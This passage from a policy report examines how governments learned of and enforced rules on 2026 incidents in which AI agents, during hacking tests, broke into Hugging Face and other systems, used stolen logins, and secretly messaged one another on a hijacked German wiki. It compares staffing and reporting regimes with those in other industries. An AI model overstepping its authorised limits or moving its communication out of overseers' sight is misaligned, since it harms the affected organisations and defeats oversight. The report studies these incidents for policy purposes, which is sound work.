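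The state definition of deception fits these cases poorly because the models seem to have misunderstood their situation, not misled Anthropic. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model, so none of the four categories would have required an incident report about it. Guru suggested that lawmakers might need to reconsider the computing threshold, since less capable models could also do dangerous things.

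Anthropic's search also suggests that such events are easy to miss. It found three cases in 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that checked a random sample of 1,000 logs would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any. However, that rate comes from hacking tests at one company and is not an estimate for AI models in general.

Meta made a similar disclosure about a week later. Axios reported that both companies said their models had hacked real-world systems in tests before release. Officials heard about these cases partly because Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents. Without that first detection, the logs might have gone unread.

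### The German wiki

The agents' use of a German website began before the Hugging Face break-in but became public after it. For two months in the spring, agents passed messages to one another on DSEwiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site'* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP.

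Outside researchers reconstructed how OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and made it public. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the EU AI Office had caught the takeover. It also cited Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything. Euronews' *Abtrünnige OpenAI-Agenten kapern deutsches Wiki* (2026) also said the incident had stayed secret for weeks. It is unclear how OpenAI's leaders first found out.

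OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and promised a framework for disclosing such events (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026). Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, 2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take and that such reports are "not just a tick-box", but he would not say when OpenAI had sent its report.

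Only the Commission and OpenAI know when OpenAI filed the report, which makes it hard to judge how well the EU's system worked. If OpenAI filed soon after its leaders learned of the takeover, the system worked, and the Commission knew weeks before the public did. If OpenAI filed only after researchers had begun to publish, the Commission gained a formal document but little advance warning.

The legal basis for the filing is also uncertain. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, but The Next Web pointed out that nobody had stolen anything or shown measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI may have filed because it believed it had to, or because filing seemed prudent when the Commission had just gained the power to fine it. If the agents ran on unreleased models, the Act's exemption for testing before release might also apply.

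If a company filed a report without a clear duty to do so, that would count in the EU's favour. Broad wording and the possibility of a large fine can lead a cautious company to report doubtful cases, whereas a narrow definition such as California's gives it a reason to conclude that it need not. The wiki case fits this explanation, but confirming it would require knowing why and when OpenAI filed.

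The Commission followed up on the report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quoted Regnier as saying that officials took the loss of control very seriously and were monitoring the situation closely. On 9 October, dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several attacks by AI systems that had escaped control. By 5 December, the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Seyfferth's *Laut Bloomberg* (2026).

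### Letters and subpoenas

American officials outside California had no frontier reporting law to rely on, so they began by sending letters that could not compel an answer. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing from OpenAI, partly because it had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. Casar wrote on 10 August and again on 2 September, when he complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted. He also asked how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone.

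The attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states, not including California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They relied on "public reporting", citing news stories and statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to their letter, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

In the letter, officials asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including anything about earlier intrusions, and to stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the break-in. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers. The letter came thirteen days after OpenAI's disclosure, which was reasonably quick for officials who had to learn the facts from the press, though routine deletion could already have removed some records. The demand to stop testing is harder to assess, because stopping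 could prevent another accident, but OpenAI and governments also use such tests to discover what a model can do before someone misuses it.

Several states then turned to subpoenas, which legally require a company to hand over evidence:

- **Alabama** issued a subpoena on 20 August, with answers due on 14 September. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced it four days later as part of an investigation into OpenAI's oversight and safeguards.
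- **California's** attorney general opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena on 1 October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that it followed a series of incidents, not just the Hugging Face attack.
- **Delaware's** Department of Justice served a subpoena a year after it had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, as Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November.

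Duball also noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. In their announcements, the states discussed collecting evidence but did not accuse OpenAI of a specific crime.

Alabama's subpoena rested on a single consumer-protection statute, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. States can therefore investigate an AI incident without an AI law. A subpoena can obtain internal documents that a short incident report would not contain, but officials must already know that something happened to issue one. Subpoenas are also slow. Alabama's deadline for answers fell 55 days after OpenAI named its models, too late to warn anyone about the July attack.

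In one of its sixteen requests, Alabama asked for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Those employees could tell investigators what managers knew. But staff might be more reluctant to put concerns in writing if they expect their names to reach a state prosecutor, even though the attorneys general had asked OpenAI to protect them. Investigators could reduce this risk by asking for the concerns first, and for names only where necessary.

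OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over allegations that they had shared confidential information with independent evaluators, according to Duball. One had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face review. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute, according to the Associated Press. The dismissals may make other employees more cautious about what they tell outside reviewers, and governments had relied on such a review for some of their best information about the attack.

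### The known incidents

Further cases emerged as OpenAI continued its investigation. On 28 July the company wrote of "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's login details on outside services. By 30 September it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations, Duball reported. The notices covered a wider range of conduct, including activity that may have disrupted a website, so the two disclosures are not directly comparable. Even so, the first gave officials a poor idea of how many organisations the models had affected. The cases known by 30 September included unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

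Every known incident came to light because someone noticed it and disclosed it. Hugging Face had sophisticated monitoring, and the agents on the wiki left thousands of public messages. A quiet intrusion into a small firm with no security staff might go unnoticed. The number of known cases therefore can't show how common such incidents are. It also can't show which developer is safest, because a company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

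In July, KQED warned that other developers, including Meta, might have had similar events without disclosing them. Meta disclosed one about two weeks later.

A few cases are enough to show that a gap exists. One serious break-in revealed that California's officials did not consider such an event reportable. But these cases can't show how often voluntary disclosure works, because the record is missing the incidents that companies kept quiet. The British AI Security Institute avoided this problem in its July tests because it could count the models' unauthorised actions itself, though only within those tests.

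| Incident | Who detected it | How a government learned | Did a reporting duty apply? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its models | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI then named the models publicly | Cal OES said no, though the deception category is arguable; disputed in the EU | 10 days from the first compromise to naming the models; about 8 weeks from the first internal signs |
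| German wiki, spring | Outside researchers made it public; how OpenAI found out is unclear | OpenAI's report to the Commission, and press coverage | Unclear in the EU | About 4 months from May to public confirmation; date of the EU report undisclosed |
| Anthropic's three cases | Anthropic, by searching old logs | Public statement | Probably not in California | 9 days after OpenAI's disclosure; time since the intrusions unclear |
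| Meta's case | Unclear | Public statement | Probably not in California | About a week after Anthropic's statement; time since the intrusion unclear |
| OpenAI's later cases, including government websites | Unclear for many of them | Notices to affected organisations, and press coverage | Unclear; depends on the case | OpenAI gave the total of 100 notices 10 weeks after its first disclosure |
| British institute's tests, July | The institute | It ran the tests itself | No | No wait for a developer's report |

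## How does a shortage of staff limit enforcement?

An understaffed agency may leave reports unread, miss what a company has left out, or lack the lawyers to take the company to court. The EU AI Office and the American state offices all have few people for this work. In California in 2026, however, the law's narrow definition of an incident was probably a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the shortage of staff.

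### How many people there are

The EU AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The two teams closest to frontier developers were AI safety, with 38 people, and regulation and compliance, with 34.

Other published figures look lower. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants active enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the staff of the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36. The figures are consistent if each of these counts a single team. The 36 probably refers to the safety team at a slightly different date, while Touzet's 35 could refer to either team.

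The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Office has 145 staff, but some of them do other work. If both teams dealt only with general-purpose models and received every new post, they would have 110 people. If the safety team alone received every new post, it would have 76, less than half of what Pour Demain recommended.

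That recommendation is one think tank's view of a future workload, but five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission in May with a similar worry. The workload is also likely to grow, because amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would make the Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms. Some of the new staff may work on that supervision.

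California's Justice Department estimated in August 2025 that it would need eight people for SB 53, including lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The staff and outside consultants would cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The department said it could carry out the law only with new money, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). This estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, under which the Attorney General would have received and reviewed the incident reports.

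Lawmakers later gave that job to Cal OES, but too late for the bill's fiscal analysis to include the agency's costs. They therefore passed the bill without an official estimate of what the agency would need. The state administration acknowledged the late change and the omission in the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March.

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two posts for Cal OES and eight for the Justice Department, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). A Senate subcommittee approved both requests 2–1 on 28 May, according to the committee's agenda for that day. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* also accepted them unchanged. The budget year began in July, six months after the law took effect.

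Cal OES has about 1,900 positions, mostly for disasters, grants and emergency communications. The same budget proposed two posts there for frontier AI and three to help cities and counties plan the rescue of pets during evacuations. It proposed another two posts for a guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity, and those staff might be able to help with a technical report.

| Agency or team | Staff or posts | Cost |
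|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, all teams | 145 in July 2026; 38 more proposed for 2027 | |
| EU AI Office, safety team | 38 | |
| EU AI Office, regulation and compliance team | 34 | |
| Cal OES, for SB 53 | 2 posts from 2026–27 | $618,000 a year |
| California Justice Department, for SB 53 | 8 posts from 2026–27 | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |
| New York's DIGIT office | First full-time hire in September 2026 | |

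New York's office made that first hire about three months before its law takes effect. The state Attorney General's AI unit is even newer. CAISI has testers, which the state offices largely lack, but in November ABC News described it as tiny. The UK AI Security Institute does not enforce any reporting law, so its staff can help enforcement only by testing models and sharing what they learn.

### From the inbox to the courtroom

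A report may pass through seven steps, which require different skills.

| Step | What officials must do | What goes wrong if people, skills or access are short |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Run a secure channel and confirm receipt | An urgent report waits over a weekend |
| Sorting | Decide which reports to study first | A serious report waits behind trivial ones |
| Checking | Compare the report with test results and earlier filings | Officials accept the company's own description |
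| Asking for more | Write precise questions and pursue the answers | The company answers vaguely and nobody objects |
| Inspection | Examine logs or run the model | Officials rely on the company's tests |
| Penalty | Prove a violation and judge how serious it was | Officials give advice instead, or drop the matter |
| Court | Litigate against a company with ample money | The agency can bring very few cases |

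In the invented case of the stolen password, the developer might report only "brief unauthorised network access, resolved". A clerk could log the report and send a receipt. An official sorting the report would need to know enough about hacking to ask how the model got the password and whether it had tried the password elsewhere. Someone who can read server logs would have to check the answers. An evaluator with access to the model could then test whether it would do the same again.

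*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats how California sorts incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Few people can do this sorting well, and AI companies want to hire them too. Since working on the report, one author has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

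California's investigation of OpenAI suggests that getting more information can be hard. The state sued the company in mid-November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also called OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (quoted in CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations yet, but they suggest that even a subpoena may produce little unless officials have time to study the reply and demand what is missing.

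The lawsuit is also evidence that a shortage of staff doesn't explain every problem with enforcement. California sued about four months after OpenAI's public disclosure. Its Justice Department has about 6,100 positions and can move lawyers to a case this prominent. It is less likely to do that for a routine report that looks slightly wrong.

Court cases can occupy lawyers for years. In the same budget, the department asked for two lawyers and a legal secretary to pursue illegal online gambling, and expected them to handle only one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. Only some of the eight SB 53 posts are for lawyers, so if frontier AI cases take as long, those posts could support just a few cases.

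A shortage at an early step can also hide a shortage at a later one. If nobody sorts the reports properly, few cases reach the inspectors or the lawyers, and the agency may seem to have enough of both.

### Eight reviewers and 200 reports

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency has eight reviewers. After leave, training and meetings, each has 1,200 hours a year for reports, so the team has 9,600. If a full review takes 120 hours, the team can complete 80 a year. Lawmakers then broaden the reporting requirement to include near misses, and 200 reports arrive in a year. The team still completes 80, so 120 reports, or 60%, go unread.

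If the reports arrive evenly and the reviewers take them in order, by the end of December the reviewers will have got only as far as those from late May. After two years at this rate, 240 reports will be waiting. The agency would need 20 reviewers to keep up.

Sorting the reports first makes much better use of the same eight people. If they spend two hours on each of the 200 reports, they use 400 hours and still have time for 76 full reviews. That is four fewer than before, but they can choose the reports that look most serious. This works only if two hours is enough to tell which reports are serious, and it may not be when a report is vague.

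One large case could disrupt this plan. If three reviewers spent half the year on an event like the Hugging Face break-in, they would use 1,800 hours, which is enough time for 15 full reviews.

The 120 hours is the most uncertain figure. If a review took only 40 hours, the eight people could handle 240 reports a year with time to spare, but they would have less chance to check whether each report was true.

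By the same arithmetic, the two people at Cal OES have 2,400 hours a year, enough for 20 full reviews. They must also read the summaries of internal use. If six large developers each sent four summaries a year, and each summary took 40 hours to study, this would take 960 hours and leave time to review 12 incident reports. That may well be enough under SB 53's current definition of an incident, because so few events qualify, but it would not be enough if California began to require reports of near misses.

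### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint relied on the rule that a large developer must follow its own published safety framework, not on an incident report.

Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have added them before release.

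OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, but accepted that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

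The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, also rejected OpenAI's explanation, saying the wording did not look ambiguous.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The formal investigation it later announced was into the Hugging Face incident. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, the California Department of Justice (2026) said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether investigators dismissed the complaint, are still working on it, or never took it up.

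To check the complaint properly, the state would need a lawyer to interpret the framework and a specialist to judge whether OpenAI's substitute tests were good enough. The specialist would probably also want to test the model. A shortage of staff could explain the lack of visible action, since the department's eight posts were still only a budget request in February. But prosecutors often keep investigations confidential, and a court might have accepted OpenAI's reading of its framework. The complaint is therefore better evidence of what kind of staff the state needs than of how a shortage affects enforcement.

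Fines are also unlikely to pay for this work. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, less than half the annual cost of the eight posts.

### Access to Mythos

Even an agency with enough evaluators may not have access to the models it needs to evaluate. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access.

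The difficulty arose partly because the Office lacked legal power. It could only ask companies for access until 2 August, when it gained the power to demand access and fine a company that refuses.

American export controls may also have contributed to the AI Office's difficulties, though the two may be unrelated. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the US government placed controls on Anthropic's newest models in June and fully withdrew them at the end of the month. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider, so Anthropic might one day face a European demand for a model that American law forbids it to share.

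The UK AI Security Institute cannot demand a model either, but it tested Mythos 5 in July with key safeguards switched off. Developers may be more willing to share a model with skilled testers who can tell them something useful and cannot fine them for what they find. If so, the AI Office could gain better access by hiring good evaluators, though its power to impose fines might still make companies cautious.

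Access has little value without people who can use it. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the most powerful models as small, and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller.

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog. The Office would not necessarily have learned of it by testing a model. Officials need incident reports as well as access to models, and therefore staff who can work with both.

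### Other reasons for weak enforcement

The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes the law as "a very light-touch approach" that is much narrower than the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than adopting a safety plan of the company's choice, being honest about it and not violating it. More staff can help a state find violations of such a law but can't make a company report what the law leaves out. Cal OES knew about the Hugging Face break-in within weeks and still concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

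Political pressure could also discourage enforcement. After the Commission announced in 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. An official might well hesitate before fining another American company. The Commission still pursued OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn.

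Officials may also prefer to settle problems through discussion, as the AI Office does. Discussion takes fewer people than a formal case, so a short-staffed office has a reason to choose it.

The AI Office has had its full powers for only four months, so the absence of fines is weak evidence about whether it has enough staff. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, although the enforcement team was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases.

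In California, the narrow law explains the missing incident reports better than a shortage of staff does. A shortage is a more plausible limit in Europe, where the reporting duty is broader and the Office has strong powers. Agencies could help separate these causes by publishing figures such as the number of reports they received, how long they took to reply, and how many formal requests they sent. Long delays for every company would suggest a shortage of staff. Quick replies followed by few formal requests would suggest a preference for dialogue, and delays only in cases against American companies would suggest political pressure.

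### Concentrating on a few developers

Touzet wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If the 72 people on the Office's safety and compliance teams worked only on those companies, there would be between 5 and 14 people for each company. At least one specialist could then get to know each company's models and notice when a report seemed unusual for that company.

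The list would need frequent revision. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that developers ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in a blind coding test. If the Office looked only at the best-known American companies, it could miss models like it. Touzet also warns against focusing only on dangers that have already caused a visible incident, because biological risks deserve attention before they cause one.

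Christoph suggests that the Office could send routine information requests to every company that has signed the Code. Officials would then have a baseline for each company before anything went wrong. Few companies have signed, so this is compatible with Touzet's advice, but the Office should ask only for what it has time to read.

### Outside auditors

Auditors can do some of the checking that an agency cannot. California has passed two laws that could help create a supply of auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

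Even with audits, officials must read the results and check that the auditors are competent and honest. Auditors will also compete with agencies for the same few specialists, at least at first. Ziosi and co-authors write that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which suggests that there are not yet enough specialists.

Auditors also need a strong reason to be thorough, because they may depend on the developer for their income. In the version of SB 53 that legislators considered in August 2025, a developer would have hired its own auditor. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $10 million for a developer. A large auditing firm could treat $10,000 as a minor expense. Lawmakers could set higher penalties, or have the agency choose the auditor and charge the developer for the audit.

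### Fees

New York already makes large developers share the cost of running its registration scheme. California pays for its SB 53 posts from its general fund, so they compete with other state spending. If six large developers split the $2.2 million cost of the Justice Department's team, each would pay about $367,000 a year, or roughly 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

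Fees would make companies pay for the supervision their products require and would let an agency hire more people as the number of developers grew. The main danger is that the agency may come to depend on the companies it supervises. A law can reduce this danger by fixing the fee in advance, so a company can't threaten to withhold it.

Lawmakers may also use the money for something else. In California, penalties from business cases go into a separate fund that pays for some consumer protection work. The state lent $280 million from this fund to its general fund over two years, with no required repayment date. Officials expected the penalty fund's balance to fall from $216 million to under $2 million by 2026–27. A frontier AI fee would need some protection against this.

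Money does not immediately produce skilled staff either. New York can charge developers, but it still had only just begun to hire in September.

### Shared expertise

Small agencies can consult specialists at larger ones. Cal OES may share incident reports with the federal government, so if its own two people did not understand a report, it could ask CAISI about it. The AI Office can appoint members of its scientific panel to evaluate a model. These arrangements work best for occasional difficult questions. An agency still needs its own staff to recognise that a question is difficult and to decide what to do with the answer.

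Secrecy limits how much agencies can share. For example, California restricts who may see internal-use summaries, which makes it harder to get help with the documents that may need it most. Borrowed experts may face the same obstacles as the agency, as the AI Office's outside evaluators did with Mythos.

Agencies can share methods more easily because methods need not contain any company's secrets. According to Christoph, the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing common approaches to evaluating AI models. Agencies could likewise agree on a short form for incident reports and a severity scale. A two-person office could then sort its reports using rules that specialists elsewhere had already tested.

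## What do reporting systems in other industries show?

Other industries' experience supports requiring companies to report serious harm while letting people report smaller problems voluntarily. The best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from American data-breach laws. In states that made companies tell a regulator about breaches, consumers reported about 10% less identity theft than they otherwise would have. Researchers know much less about how many incidents go unreported, or what an agency misses when it receives too many reports. These lessons are hard to apply to frontier AI because it has few companies, fast-changing products and failures that nobody fully understands.

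### Nine industries and seven choices

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine American industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used earlier research to identify seven ways in which reporting systems differ, then classified a selection of systems. Wei and Heim (2026) presented a shorter version at AAAI, a large AI conference.

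| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
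| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

A hazard is a dangerous condition inside a system, and it becomes a "situation" when something outside the system can trigger it. For example, a model's tendency to use stolen passwords is a hazard, and giving that model internet access creates a situation.

The classification shows which designs are common, but not whether they made an industry safer. Wei and Heim chose industries with strong reporting systems, so their sample also reveals little about industries where reporting never became established. They did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits.

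Research on reporting systems in other industries has found that few pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. Someone who fears a fine will keep quiet about a mistake that others could learn from. Regulators usually receive the reports that companies must file, while agencies without the power to punish tend to run the systems meant for learning. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that could make its own work look bad.

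In California, Cal OES receives the reports and the Attorney General enforces the law. But Cal OES may pass reports on, so a developer has little reason to expect the leniency that a pilot gets for admitting a mistake.

Most of the incidents that people can learn from are near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system that accepted only cases of major harm would have excluded over 99% of the reports. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. Most near-miss reporting systems are voluntary, and safety researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

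Mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm, and it works badly if the threshold is vague. The American road-safety regulator was once unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Some carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, or said the defects had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled cars for the faults the regulator had identified. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" in the state AI laws is similarly open to argument.

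### Aviation, and the railways that copied it

American airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Aviation workers can also report hazards and mistakes to the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system, which helped win its support.

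By 2023 the voluntary system had received more than two million reports, an average of roughly 40,000 a year. These reports have revealed hazards that no other source had shown. They include mistakes that crews corrected in time, which the mandatory system misses because they may never lead to a reportable accident. The number of reports shows that people trust the voluntary system enough to use it, but it does not measure how many accidents the system has prevented.

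Just reading 40,000 reports a year, at half an hour each, would take 20,000 hours. That is full-time work for about 17 people, if each has 1,200 hours available a year. Frontier developers alone would never file that many reports, but the users of their products could.

The share of incidents that goes unreported is rarely known, but one study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

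Having several sources can be just as useful in AI. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI had the agents' files, but neither could explain the attack on its own. The 91% figure is probably too optimistic for AI, though, because a model that copies a few files may leave only log entries that nobody reads, while a bird that hits an aircraft often leaves a dent or a carcass.

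The Federal Railroad Administration tried to repeat aviation's success with a system for reporting close calls, also run by NASA. Even with a trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought the system was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's model would suit AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. It could also be risky for an AI agency to cooperate with developers as closely as the FAA does with airlines, because a small agency that relies on developers' goodwill may start to protect their interests.

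### Nuclear power

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in that serious accidents are rare but can be enormous. For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required plant operators to telephone within one to eight hours of a significant event, depending on its severity, and to follow many of these calls with a written report within 60 days. The call lets officials respond while the operator is still finding out what went wrong. Wei and Heim think phased reporting of this kind may suit severe AI incidents too.

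Nuclear operators can also report faulty conditions that have not yet caused an event. Similarly, an AI developer might report discovering a way for its agents to switch off their monitoring, even though none had done so. Under the state laws, that discovery would not be a critical safety incident.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which is linked to the UN, runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel-cycle facilities and research reactors. It generally expects a country to have a national system before joining the one for power plants. National officials deal with local problems and pass on only the lessons that could help other countries. This limits what the agency's staff have to read, but a national official who misjudges a report can keep a useful lesson from other countries.

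These arrangements show that countries can share reports about a dangerous and commercially sensitive technology. They are weaker evidence about under-reporting, because Wei and Heim describe how the systems work but do not estimate what share of events the plants report.

### Medical devices

American manufacturers must report medical device malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients and doctors can also report problems, but manufacturers' mandatory reports make up an estimated 90% of those in the FDA's central database. If the duty ended and manufacturers stopped reporting, the FDA would lose most of the reports it receives.

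Manufacturers could supply 90% of the reports and still leave out half of the malfunctions they know about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, for example with adverse reactions to vaccines. Fear of lawsuits is probably one reason that medical incidents go unreported. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in court.

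Some problems never reach the manufacturer. A European Commission poll asked consumers whom they had told about a problem with a product. 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer, and only 10% a government agency. A voluntary government hotline would therefore miss most complaints unless companies passed them on.

In AI, the company closest to the user has often built its product on another company's model. A frontier developer may not know that a hospital's software, built on its model, has given a patient the wrong dose. A reporting duty that covers only frontier developers works best for events inside their own systems, such as an agent escaping from a test.

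### Data breaches in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a low reporting threshold. An organisation must tell its regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* counted an average of 443 notifications a day in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 160,000 in total across the countries surveyed. The average was 363 a day the year before. The rise could mean that there were more breaches, or that organisations had become better at finding them or more willing to report doubtful cases.

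The European Commission has proposed reducing the number of breach notifications. Organisations would have to notify regulators only of breaches "likely to result in a high risk" and would have 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). They would also use a common EU template, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

The regulators who would receive fewer notifications support the change. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in *Digital Omnibus* that the change would save organisations a lot of paperwork without affecting people's protection. This suggests that regulators see little value in many of the notices they now receive, but it is not direct evidence that the notices overwhelmed their staff.

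The 72-hour deadline still applies. National governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must now negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

American breach laws allow a better test because the fifty states adopted different rules at different times. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) used about twenty years of consumers' identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission. Kesari compared states that adopted a rule with groups of states without it, weighted so that their theft rates had similar trends before adoption. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference in theft rates that emerged afterwards.

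| Rule | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| They must also notify a state regulator | −9.58% |
| They must also notify credit-reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| The law sets a time limit | −9.32% |
| People can sue | −3.40% |
| The duty covers encrypted data stolen with its key | −11.46% |
| Companies must report even breaches they judge low-risk | +4.91% |

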